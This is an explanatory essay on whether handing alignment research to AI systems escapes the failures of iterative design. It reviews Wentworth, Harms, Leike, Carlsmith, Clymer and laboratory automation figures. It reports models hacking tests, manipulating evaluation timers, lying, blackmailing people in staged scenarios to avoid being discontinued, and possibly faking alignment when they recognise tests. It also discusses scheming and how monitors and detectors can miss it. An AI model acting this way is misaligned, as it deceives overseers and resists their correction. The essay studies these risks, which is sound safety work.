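# Does handing alignment research to AI escape the failure of iterative design?

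## What is iterative design, and when does it fail?

In iterative design, engineers build a version of a technology, observe what goes wrong, fix it and build again. Most technical fields work this way, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic currently use this iterative design loop to make their AI systems behave better. Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. People in that field disagree about whether the loop will keep working once the systems are far more capable. Some expect it to fail because the most dangerous faults would stay hidden until it was too late to correct them.

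A leading plan for that situation is to delegate alignment research to AI systems and have people check the results before relying on them. But checking also depends on noticing faults in time. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2023 that if people cannot see certain faults in an AI system, they may be no better at seeing faults in the research it produces. How serious this worry is depends on why the loop would fail, and Wentworth had given his account of that in an August 2022 essay.

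### Where the loop works

Car safety is a good example of iterative design working. A carmaker crashes test cars, and the results give a decent though imperfect idea of what would happen in a real crash. Drivers then try the car on quiet roads, where a faulty steering wheel will probably show up. If a fault gets past both stages, it usually causes a handful of accidents before the company recalls the car, changes the design and tests it again. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky wishes that AI safety research looked like this. He says that in fields such as medicine, chemistry and software, people can likewise watch a product while the stakes are low and learn how it will perform when they are high.

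For iterative design to work, a fault has to occur during testing or early use, and somebody has to recognise it as a fault. The repair has to remove the fault itself, not just its symptoms. The damage in the meantime has to be small enough to allow another round.

AI developers use a version of the same cycle. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict text, and developers then shape its behaviour with further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Developers also test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They look at where the model does badly and train it again.

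Ratings and benchmark scores are proxies for properties nobody can measure directly, such as honesty. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, describes several forms. A model may pass the visible test cases of a programming problem without solving the problem, interfere with the environment in which the test runs, or neglect aspects of quality that go unmeasured. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reported frontier models using cached answers and manipulating an evaluation's timer. More reinforcement learning may make this worse. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with R1-Zero, a variant that had gone through reinforcement learning. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, the exploit rates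 were 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The comparison covers one model family under one protocol, so it is only suggestive.

Scheming is more serious than reward hacking. A scheming system strategically pursues an objective that it hides from its developers. Reward hacking is often visible in the record of what a model did, but a competent schemer would keep its objective out of that record.

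The loop has worked rather well on faults that people can see. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, described several in the models of early 2025 in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to hack test cases, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the early models with heavy reinforcement learning would blackmail people in staged scenarios to avoid being discontinued. Anthropic wrote training examples, prompts and reward data to counter that last kind of behaviour, and Leike reported in January 2026 that its rate had been essentially zero in the company's models since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the previous September.

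He also called this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which an Anthropic researcher first wrote for colleagues, explains that developers have ground truth, a dependable answer to work from, when a person can read a transcript and judge directly whether the behaviour in it is bad. They can then iterate towards a fix. They lose that ground truth when a system's actions are too complex for its overseers to follow and its problems are too subtle for them to catch.

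### Wentworth's argument

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that anyone who wants to reduce the risk of AI killing everyone should work on the futures in which iterative design fails. If iterative design can handle alignment, people will see the problems and fix them, and humanity probably survives without special help. Most of the futures in which AI kills everyone are therefore ones in which iterative design failed.

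A reader could accept every step of this argument and still think the loop is unlikely to fail. In the discussion under the essay, however, Wentworth put the probability that the loop fails to align artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work) close to 1. He said that most of his reasons are in the essay's examples. The examples are worth considering separately because they show the loop failing in different places.

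A sudden jump in capabilities breaks the last step of iterative design, rebuilding. The first system to make the jump has to be right on the first attempt, because a powerful system with the wrong aims may leave nobody able to make a second. A reader of the essay suggested that the underlying problem is irreversible catastrophe, and that speed only determines how many rounds developers get before it, with none if the jump is extreme and a limited number if progress is gradual but competitive. Wentworth accepted the correction. It makes the point harder to dismiss, because developers still face a deadline when progress is slow, and the problem keeps changing as the systems improve. In a statement OpenAI published in September 2026, the author expects the systems of the next few years to bring further capability jumps, at least as large as the recent ones, and to drive more and more of their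 own development.

Deception undermines the second step, observation, because developers learn little from watching a system that behaves well in order to mislead them. Karnofsky gives the example of developers who see signs of deceptive behaviour, change the training, and then find fewer incidents. The system may have become less deceptive, or it may have become better at deceiving or at judging when it would get caught, and now deceives only where nobody is likely to look. The number of incidents would be the same in each case, so developers can't use it to tell which happened. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while rivals failed their drug tests, and whose doping programme came to light more than five years after his last Tour de France win.

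So far this is mostly a worry about future systems. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Boaz Barak (2026) sees no very significant scheming in present models. He calls this perhaps the most important good news in AI safety, because it lets developers use models to monitor other models. He also grants that models are already aware enough of their situation that even measuring their alignment would be hard if they became schemers.

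Wentworth thinks both of these failures are well known and spends most of the essay on plainer ones. In one example, a software executive worried about errors in the company's product pays developers for every change that lowers the rate of error messages on his dashboard and docks them for every change that raises it. A few real problems get fixed early on, but the developers soon stop writing code that reports errors, and the software fails silently. Over time the product gets worse while the dashboard looks better. Here the third step, the fix, damages the second, because each round of fixes removes some of the signal that the next round needs.

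Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same structure. A person judges whether what the AI did looks good, and training pushes the AI towards whatever earned approval. People systematically overlook some mistakes, so the training favours those mistakes. This can happen without the AI trying to deceive anyone, and it applies to weak systems as much as to strong ones. He extends the argument to an organisation that finds problems in advance, tries to train them away, and ends up making them hard to notice. Real companies hide problems from themselves all the time, and the world has survived. Wentworth attributes this to twentieth-century organisations lacking the means to wipe out humanity. A commenter suggested instead that dysfunctional firms and governments lose customers, elections or citizens long before they endanger everyone, and their members move on to healthier ones. If so, this is reassuring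 about AI only to the extent that AI systems face similar competition and are similarly replaceable, which other readers doubted.

A fault can also go unseen when nobody is hiding it or has an incentive to. Imagine that somebody asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that will run in a garage. The design works as promised, the plans spread online, and the world has clean power. But nobody thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, and the model would have truthfully answered that it could. Observation fails again, this time because none of the tests the generator passed checked for that danger. Testing does sometimes reveal problems nobody was looking for, as Wentworth allows, but only when the failure happens during the test.

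One could have an AI suggest the questions. Wentworth replies with a story about a medieval lord at war with someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord sees the enemy's technologist run water through a heap of dung over a hole and then mix in coal and brimstone, but he can't recognise what this means, and it looks no more dangerous to him than a shaman's ceremony. An AI could warn him that the powder will explode. A second AI might tell him that the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places and find gaps in his defences. Even after hearing the two argue, the lord lacks the background to tell which is right. He could try the recipe himself, but he would be handling explosives by following a procedure he doesn't understand, from a source he has no reason to trust.

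Hiring experts shifts the difficulty to choosing them. People who know little about software cannot tell good software engineers from bad ones, and Wentworth believes the same holds in most fields, apart from a few general tricks for spotting competence. Someone who cannot tell that they have chosen the wrong adviser cannot find a better one by iterating. This example is the most relevant to delegation because an AI system that does alignment research is an adviser of this kind.

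Leaded petrol is an example of harm that appears slowly. It made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test of ordinary length would have revealed what it did to people. Its effects became clear only after decades of use across whole populations, too late for iterative design to prevent the harm. The example is weaker as history than it looks, because one commenter objected that the inventors knew they were doing harm and went ahead for profit. In that case, people had some of the information but lacked the will to act on it.

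The failure Wentworth considers most fundamental is lacking a standard for what counts as going wrong, a failure he takes from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different methods of persuasion and keep those that work, because a vote is easy to count. Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder to improve this way, because no short-term measurement shows whether the help worked. The obvious measure, whether Bob now feels sure, would reward persuasion just as much. Likewise, reported crime is easier to measure than crime prevented, and stated satisfaction is easier to measure than whether someone has a good life. People can patch such proxies for a time, but Christiano expects the patching to become too complicated for human reasoning, so that it too has to rely on trial and error towards something measurable.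 Without a standard for what counts as going wrong, the rest of the design process can run smoothly towards the wrong goal. Wentworth thinks alignment is especially exposed because working out what people want is a central part of the problem, whereas in other fields it is mostly settled beforehand.

### Objections: feedback comes in degrees

The sharpest criticism in the comments was that the essay divides the future into worlds where iterative design works and worlds where it fails, whereas RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. If the usefulness of iteration varies continuously, and humanity survives if it passes some threshold, then RLHF could carry the field part of the way, perhaps far enough. The critic thought it probably would help if developers did not overuse it. Wentworth answered that iteration happens anyway, because companies train away the faults that their customers,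 engineers and testers notice. Extra work on RLHF by alignment researchers would matter only if this commercial effort fell just short and the research made up the difference, and he considered such cases too rare to plan around. The critic replied that in the middle of the range there are cases where RLHF works only because people researched it beforehand, or where finding its failures early led to better methods.

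Neither Wentworth nor the critic had evidence about how the difficulty of alignment is distributed, so this part of the dispute rests on intuition about near misses. But the criticism weakens the step from "the loop has failure modes" to "the loop fails". Each of Wentworth's examples shows a fault that a given test would miss, but the examples don't show how many faults get through or whether those faults are fatal. The critic also pointed out that Christiano, whose argument Wentworth relies on most, gives the effect far less weight than he does.

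Later evidence bears on whether training repairs faults or conceals them. Anthropic's main measure of alignment is automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to provoke misbehaviour from the model under test and another model judges the transcript. A model that recognises the test could behave well only because it is being tested. According to Leike, Anthropic found that one set of training data was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being evaluated, and removed that data. The model then showed less of this awareness and also misbehaved less. If it had been behaving well mainly because it recognised the tests, one would expect it to misbehave more. This is evidence against the simplest version of the software executive's story. But it covers only misbehaviour that the auditing agent tried to provoke and the judge could recognise, and Leike himself calls the measure very imperfect.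 Critics of such optimism add that laboratories train against whatever misalignment they observe, so their models will come to look aligned whether or not they are.

Another commenter objected that nearly all technical progress in other fields has come from iteration, so a proposal to do without it starts at a disadvantage, and that concentrating on the hard cases makes sense only if somebody can make headway on them. The commenter added that a problem that looks impossible to test can sometimes be recast, and gave the example of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. Researchers posed this problem in a form that lets one person propose a toy solution and another look for a counterexample, which gives quick feedback on paper without any dangerous system. Wentworth agreed with much of this. He wrote that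 making hidden things visible enough to iterate on is one of the main lines of attack, and he values interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, for that reason.

Model organisms are a laboratory version of the same approach. Researchers train a model to have a particular hidden fault, then test which methods find or remove it. They know the right answer because they planted the fault. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* recommends using model organisms to test methods for cases in which nobody can reliably evaluate a real system. The weakness is that natural faults may look quite different from planted ones, and no model organism can show on its own whether a method that works on planted faults also works on natural ones.

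### The reply of October 2025

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (Max Harms, 2025) examines whether the list of failures in Wentworth's 2022 essay rules out every path to success. Harms favours AI with no values of its own. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he described the only safe design as one that defers entirely to its human operators and willingly lets them modify it. Such a system is called corrigible. Wentworth had challenged Harms's proposal, citing the 2022 essay as a reason why present training methods could not produce a corrigible agent.

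Harms concedes that an attempt to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail, even without politics or a race between developers. He disputes only Wentworth's certainty. He imagines Yunna, an AI of roughly human level that runs in thousands of cooperating copies and reasons in readable text. Its developers have trained it on a huge number of examples of corrigible behaviour, each checked by several people. Some of the examples are still wrong, so Yunna starts out slightly misaligned, but specialists study its internals, other staff set traps for it, and it answers to one wise and cautious person. Harms asks whether such a team could iterate from there to a fully corrigible system.

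He thinks each of the failures Wentworth describes could happen. A large enough jump in capability would make the whole process fail. Training might make Yunna value *visible* corrigibility, so that it gives reassuring accounts of its own obedience and manipulates its overseers without planning to. Nobody can write down exactly what corrigibility is, and an AI trained to help clarify the concept would also be learning to persuade. But he doesn't think any of these problems makes failure certain. Alert observers might notice a jump and shut the system down. Corrigibility may be a simpler target than all of human values. And he believes people can check conceptual progress fairly robustly, provided the AI is not radically superhuman. They could run its writing through paraphrasing programs to remove manipulation, then give the result to a council of sceptical philosophers and researchers.

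Harms then merges the list into three dangers and guesses that capability jumps have a 25% chance of bringing disaster, deception and hidden problems 50%, and confusion about the goal and how to measure it 70%. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. He describes the exercise as thinking out loud, so this figure is only a rough guess. Still, he considers confusion about the goal the most likely to bring disaster, and another round of testing helps least there, so his optimism depends heavily on the council of sceptics.

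Wentworth replied in the comments that training acts on outputs, so it can select for a system that writes as though it had searched its own mind for schemes, but not for one that actually does the search. Faking the search, he added, may well be easier than doing it. Harms compared the problem to teaching algebra. A teacher sees only the pupil's answers, and any correct answer could come from cheating or shallow tricks. But the teacher can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for essays, and may eventually reasonably conclude that the pupil knows algebra. Harms granted that motives are harder to test than skills, especially in an agent that knows someone is watching, but maintained that the tests still give evidence.

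Wentworth thinks that people who measure an easy thing to learn about a hard one are usually wrong about how the two are connected. They are so unreliable about this that the result is as likely to move them in the wrong direction as the right one, and they would do better to ignore it. Harms had asked whether many fields face equally awkward problems and make progress anyway. Wentworth answered that most of them don't make progress. The ones that do have found some way around the difficulty, such as a market in which a fair share of customers can recognise a bad product, and the others mostly stand still or produce an imitation of progress.

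## What do the plans to automate alignment research propose?

Under the plans to automate alignment research, people would only have to build and check one AI system that does alignment research well. This is a smaller task than aligning a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human expert. The first system would help align a somewhat more capable one, which would help align the next. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued for this approach in a 2022 essay, and later authors have mostly worked on when people could safely rely on each system in the series.

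### From Leike's essay to Superalignment

Leike borrowed the term "minimal viable product" (MVP) from business, where it means the simplest usable version of a product. His alignment MVP is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. He argued that humanity can currently solve only a tiny part of all problems, so a permanent solution to alignment may be beyond people working alone. A system that matches the best human experts may be achievable, and it could help without being smarter than they are because it could work faster and try many more ideas at once.

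He also had a practical reason, which was that alignment teams had more promising projects than people to carry them out. If AI systems could do some of the work, an organisation could use money and computing power to make progress on alignment without first finding more researchers. People would choose among the results. Leike asked what the best of a hundred, or a million, alignment ideas from a future language model would look like.

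The plan therefore needs somebody who can recognise the best idea. Leike found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one. He added that if people can't recognise good proposals even with AI help, they won't adopt good proposals from human researchers either.

The main drawback Leike saw was that empirical alignment research and ordinary machine-learning research involve similar daily work, so a system that can do one can probably do the other and might speed up AI capabilities more than alignment. He expected machine-learning research to be automated anyway, in which case an alignment MVP would not change the overall pace of AI progress much.

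A year later OpenAI made this its official strategy. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI planned to run this system on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence in repeated steps. The company aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

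The team planned to train the first automated researcher using scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate work that is hard to judge unaided. It would also study how training on tasks that people can supervise carries over to tasks they can't. It would then automate the search for problems in the system's behaviour and internals, and finally test its techniques on deliberately misaligned models. AI would do much of the checking, but people would make the final judgement. According to a footnote in the announcement, solving the problem included convincing the machine-learning and safety community that it had been solved.

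On the 80,000 Hours podcast that year, Leike said that nobody knew how to align a superintelligence and that people might never have to work it out. He said they needed to align the next generation of models, which he considered substantially easier, and he thought the approach was "pretty likely going to work".

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25, moving its members elsewhere in the company. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported OpenAI's statement that it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Jeremy Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised 20% of computing power. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips, and one source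 said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

Superalignment's end is poor evidence about whether the method works, because nobody tried it at the promised scale. It is better evidence that a company can publicly commit to the plan and then not provide the resources.

### The reasons for delegating

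The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues more fully for the strategy in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He requires more of an alignment MVP than Leike did, saying it must perform all the intellectual tasks of alignment research safely and at least as well as top human experts.

Carlsmith's main worry is time. AI companies may soon automate much of their capabilities work, and each improved system would then help to build the next one faster. If safety work still depended on human researchers, who are few and slow by comparison, they would probably not finish in time unless the problem turned out to need little work. Carlsmith wants companies or governments to slow capabilities down, but he doubts that they would hold back for long. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher who published his own proposal in 2025, roughly calculates that AI researchers working at ten times human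 speed would do five years of work in six months.

Carlsmith also argues that it is easier for people to build an alignment MVP and reach an aligned superintelligence with its help than to do all the alignment research themselves. An aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, because it could do the research at least as well as the experts. Weaker systems would probably count too, and he assumes that they are no harder to align. Building an alignment MVP is therefore no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and people who could build the superintelligence on their own could also do it with an MVP's help. But people might be able to build an alignment MVP and still be unable to reach an aligned superintelligence without it.

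The argument is sound if one accepts the assumption about weaker systems, but both tasks could still be too hard for people. Carlsmith believes the MVP is much easier, but he acknowledges that others could dispute this, since almost all of the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence might already arise in safely automating expert-level research. The argument also compares only how hard the two systems are to build, and doesn't show that people could tell when they had succeeded.

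Critics sometimes mock the strategy as getting AI to do "our alignment homework". Carlsmith replies that hardly anyone objects in this way to automating cancer research or programming, and that most people already picture AI capabilities advancing through gradual automation. He thinks it unwise to count on alternatives such as a long global pause or using AI to develop software copies of human brains that could do the research.

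### The chain from one system to the next

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) set out the structure that these proposals broadly share. They describe it in order to criticise it, but their version makes it easy to see where people check something. They number the successive AI systems Agent 0, Agent 1 and so on.

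Agent 0 can write code, run experiments and design tests. People have to check that it is not scheming before they rely on it. The rest of the chain depends on this check, because a scheming Agent 0 could sabotage the research meant to make Agent 1 safe.

Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on ways to align Agent 1. At this early stage, people choose the targets and research directions. They also judge whether a finding would hold outside the experiment, and whether a model has improved or only learned to score well. The agents make many small judgements too, such as which behaviours to look for and how to present a result, and these affect the evidence people see.

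Next, people combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that Agent 1 is not scheming. They deploy Agent 1 if the estimate is high enough. Agent 1 will then help align and assess Agent 2, so they also have to estimate, as part of the safety assessment, whether anyone will be able to judge Agent 1's research well enough to produce a sound assessment of Agent 2.

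The agents do more of the work each time the cycle repeats. In later rounds they invent new research methods and measures, and increasingly write the safety assessments, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to people. People still check the finished research and assessments and decide which projects get resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare this role to that of a funding body evaluating the results of a grant. Once the agents outperform people at every relevant task, they take over the main responsibility for the research.

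The hope is that if each system is only a little more capable than the last, its predecessor will be able to do the research needed to align it. Clymer defended this idea in the discussion of his proposal, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. He imagined an AI that faithfully simulates the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky working for three months. Copies of this simulation would build and check one that can do six months of work, which would do the same for a twelve-month version, and so on until the simulations could do decades of work. Because the tasks change only slightly at each step, Clymer thinks a simulation that behaved well in tests is unlikely to behave very differently afterwards unless it was faking. The main check at each step is therefore whether the new simulation is only pretending to be aligned.

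In the same discussion, Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to the people running a government. Clymer agreed that control would not last to the end of the chain. The people at the start could not prevent the final simulation from doing harm if it tried. They would have to trust it because they had trusted the first simulation to produce a trustworthy successor, that successor to produce another, and so on.

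Small errors could still build up from one system to the next. Clymer suggests that alignment may be like a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push. If so, each generation of systems would notice and repair slight faults before they grew. He says he doesn't know whether real systems would behave like this.

Another participant objected that many simulations working for three months can't in general replace one working for six, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Clymer answered that the simulations were only an illustration. He expects developers to train agents more capable than themselves, mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, plus some training with scalable oversight. Those agents would build their successors in much the same way until they found better methods.

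### From checked research to a full hand-off

An alignment MVP can be as good as the best human researchers and still work under human supervision. Carlsmith distinguishes this from a hand-off, in which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Supervision need not delay the research, because the AI systems could keep working while people evaluated the work as it appeared and stepped in only when they found a problem. Carlsmith notes that they would have to find it before it was too late, which the iterative design loop also requires.

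Clymer aims for the hand-off, which he calls "passing the buck". At that point, AI agents do most of a company's AI research and human oversight has little effect on safety. He expects human influence to decline gradually, so a company could reach this point without deciding to. In his example, a company has already handed the work over even though a researcher must press an "approve" button before each deployment. The agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, so the researcher can't keep up and would not know if they had faked their safety results.

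Clymer thinks a company that deliberately hands research over to AI agents should first establish that they are more capable than the people they replace at everything the job requires, and also more trustworthy. He thinks capability is easier to test. Staff can question the agents at length and watch how they do on real tasks. Developers could also leave a year's safety research out of the training data and see whether the agents rediscover it.

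He offers several arguments for trustworthiness that a developer could combine. Tests may show that the agents behave safely on similar work and are not faking it. The agents may monitor one another so closely that several would have to misbehave at about the same time to do damage. Rewards and penalties may give them reasons to behave. Or an earlier AI system, working under human supervision, may have studied whether to hand over so thoroughly that more human work would add little. People would then check samples of that system's records. For example, a reviewer might ask whether the agents had considered a certain objection, and an agent would point to where they had.

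These checks would all come before the hand-off. Afterwards, safety would depend on the AI systems checking themselves and their successors. Clymer asks only whether this would be safer than keeping people in charge, since human overseers also make mistakes and can leak secrets. Even if it were safer, a great deal of risk could remain.

### What the laboratories were aiming for in late 2026

OpenAI now describes its goal as automating AI research in general. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI systems that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. It defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction,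 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and wants this system to work under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment. It suggests that such a system could also be an automated alignment researcher.

According to OpenAI, people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning was a minimal part of its coding agents' output. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These measurements don't separate alignment research from other work. OpenAI also says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable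 successors, and that it can't assume alignment will keep pace.

Anthropic published its own figures eleven days later. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In over 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborates with people, which means it does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges some limits, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

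The 26% covers all AI research and development, so it doesn't measure how much alignment research Claude leads. The closest thing to a separate figure comes from Anthropic's use of computing power during one week in July. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion that AI was driving. If the two figures are comparable, the share of computing power that was AI-driven was about twice as high for safety work as for AI research and development overall. Anthropic calls both figures conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing.

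The same publication shows how little of the agents' activity people see. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. One automated monitor examined every action before it took effect, and another flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reached a person. These monitors look for harmful behaviour, so an agent could draw a wrong conclusion from an experiment without being flagged.

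The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review of ordinary code had also become the constraint on Anthropic's work as Claude produced more code.

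## Why might delegation run into the same failure?

Under all of these plans, people have to judge research done by AI systems, at least for a time. In March 2023, a few months before OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, John Wentworth argued that people who delegated alignment research would probably judge it badly without noticing.

### The client who doesn't know what to ask for

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) starts from a comedy sketch called "The Expert", in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. On a flat sheet of paper, not even three lines can all be perpendicular to one another, but the client doesn't know enough about lines to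 see that the request makes no sense.

A well-meaning expert might ignore the impossible parts and deliver something useful anyway. The expert might also deliver something that looks right and hide its defects, or each side might believe it has understood the other when neither has. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI would be in the client's position, and that they would know very little about what they were ordering. His argument has four steps:

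1. Iteration repairs only the failures that someone notices.
2. A client who could not do a piece of work often cannot tell whether someone else has done it well.
3. When such a client delegates the work, it can therefore fail without the client noticing.
4. The client then has nothing to iterate on.

This can all happen without a dishonest AI. In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of the plan it has just proposed. The model is an older kind that has only learned to continue text, so it predicts what would typically follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that this is all it is doing. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them and decides to trust the answer. Neither notices that the answer doesn't depend on whether the plan will turn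 out well.

Wentworth expects at least about 30% of the people who want to delegate alignment to spot this mistake, and he expects real mistakes to be subtler. The example is also dated, since developers now train chat models to answer questions. But it shows how a sound check can mislead. The colleague tested for deception and got the right result, but the boss treated that result as the answer to a different question.

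In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth describes the difficulty of choosing advisers. The same difficulty applies to delegating alignment research to AI, where deciding which behaviour to train or prompt for is the equivalent of hiring. Raters who can't tell expert writing about alignment from confident imitations can't reliably reward the expert writing.

### Testing the system and testing the research

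Delegation involves two easily confused cycles of trial and correction, a system loop and a research loop. In the system loop, developers build an AI system, test it, change it and test it again. In the research loop, people examine the claims and methods they use to interpret those tests, and revise any that turn out to be wrong. A company could run the system loop diligently for years with a bad method that the research loop never caught.

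Suppose a company asks an AI research agent for a way to detect deception. The agent instructs a model to lie in half of a large set of conversations and to be truthful in the rest. It then builds a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and the detector catches 95% of the lies in new conversations of the same kind. The code works, the data are genuine, and the human reviewers find no mistake in the report. But the detector has learned to recognise a model following an instruction to say something false. A model that misleads people on its own initiative has no such instruction, so the detector doesn't flag it.

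The company now uses the detector on every new model. Early versions set off a few alarms, the developers adjust the training, and the alarms stop. Everyone involved thinks the process is working well. Further rounds won't expose the fault, because each relies on the same detector.

Suppose the developers initially put the chance that a new model deceives people on its own initiative at 20%, and the detector never gives a false alarm. If the detector caught 95% of such models, a test with no alarms would lower that chance to about 1%. Since it catches none of them, the chance after the test is still 20%. The developers believe it is about 1% and decide whether to deploy the model on that basis.

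The research loop could still correct this failure. A reviewer might ask whether lying on instruction resembles other lying, train a model to deceive in pursuit of its own goals, and find that the detector misses it. The company could then improve the detector, which would make its tests informative again. But someone has to think to ask the question, and Wentworth doubts that an ignorant client would.

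The essay *Automation collapse* explains why a company can't skip the research loop by letting AI systems invent safety methods and looking only at how the resulting models perform in tests. Someone still needs a good reason to believe that the tests would catch an unsafe model. If people have such a reason, they have in effect designed a safety method themselves and left an AI to fill in the details, so they should examine it as critically as any other human-designed method. If they don't, they have to study the AI's own reasoning about why its method is safe, which may be hard.

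A reader of the essay gave a more general version of the argument. People can examine the plan of a process before running it, or run it and examine the output. Either way, they need an argument that connects what they see to safety. An AI could write that argument, but people would first need a reason to think that an argument they find convincing is likely to be correct.

Experimenters can rely less on human judgement by choosing suitable tasks. Anthropic considers it comparatively safe to automate work on failures that already have public benchmarks, since an objective score replaces a fallible reviewer. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges that such evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in deployment. People still have to judge how far a better score reflects less misalignment there.

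Asking another AI to look for gaps is of limited help. In the discussion of Carlsmith's 2025 essay, a commenter described asking a language model whether a paper lacks any key concept. The commenter can usually check a gap that the model names, but has nothing to check when it names none, and has received polite answers that left serious confusions unmentioned. Carlsmith replied that, as long as the AI isn't deliberately withholding information, people face a similar problem in other fields. For example, an AI suggesting improvements to language model design may also leave out the best ones. The commenter roughly agreed, and expected commercial pressure to make AI systems better at such work.

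If the AI overlooks a better design for a company's model, the company loses some efficiency, but what it overlooks in alignment research could be the reason the safety evidence is worthless. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between failing to find a way to align the next system and wrongly believing that one has found it. People who know they have failed can hold the system back, while those who wrongly believe they have succeeded deploy it.

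### How ignorant is the client?

Wentworth's conclusion depends on how often clients fail to recognise bad work, and he claims less about this than the sketch suggests. In the comments, he wrote that problems are the default but not guaranteed when people delegate work they couldn't do themselves. He also expects mild failures, in which the client gets a worse result than was possible, to be more common than total ones.

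Wentworth gives the example of his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid someone to write a simple app for keeping track of customers. It turned out badly. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that people don't need to know how to program to see that software is slow and full of bugs. Wentworth agreed and said his uncle had noticed, but couldn't recognise a competent developer and couldn't afford to keep paying developers for complete apps until he found one. Fischer answered that running out of money is a practical problem and doesn't support a general claim about delegation.

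Fischer is right that the uncle's failure was visible, so it is a poor example of the third step in the argument. But it does show that noticing a failure isn't enough if the client can't pick a better developer or pay for another attempt.

In many kinds of work, clients who can't judge the work itself can eventually see whether it succeeded. A participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay noted that a firm with a bad head of marketing will sooner or later notice that it has no new customers, and that when an AI cheats on a programming task, people notice because the program doesn't work. The participant thought alignment was more like designing a bridge, where the failure comes much later and is catastrophic. Wentworth's argument therefore applies mainly to research on systems that nobody can safely test by letting them fail, and has little force for faults that show up harmlessly in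 ordinary use.

Even when the client learns nothing from the results, other experts can criticise the work. Wentworth gives the example of medicine, where placebos easily fool patients but other doctors have at least some idea of which treatments should work. This helps less if the experts disagree, and Carlsmith points out that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work in their field is any good. A developer that wanted its AI to match the top human experts would first have to decide who those experts were.

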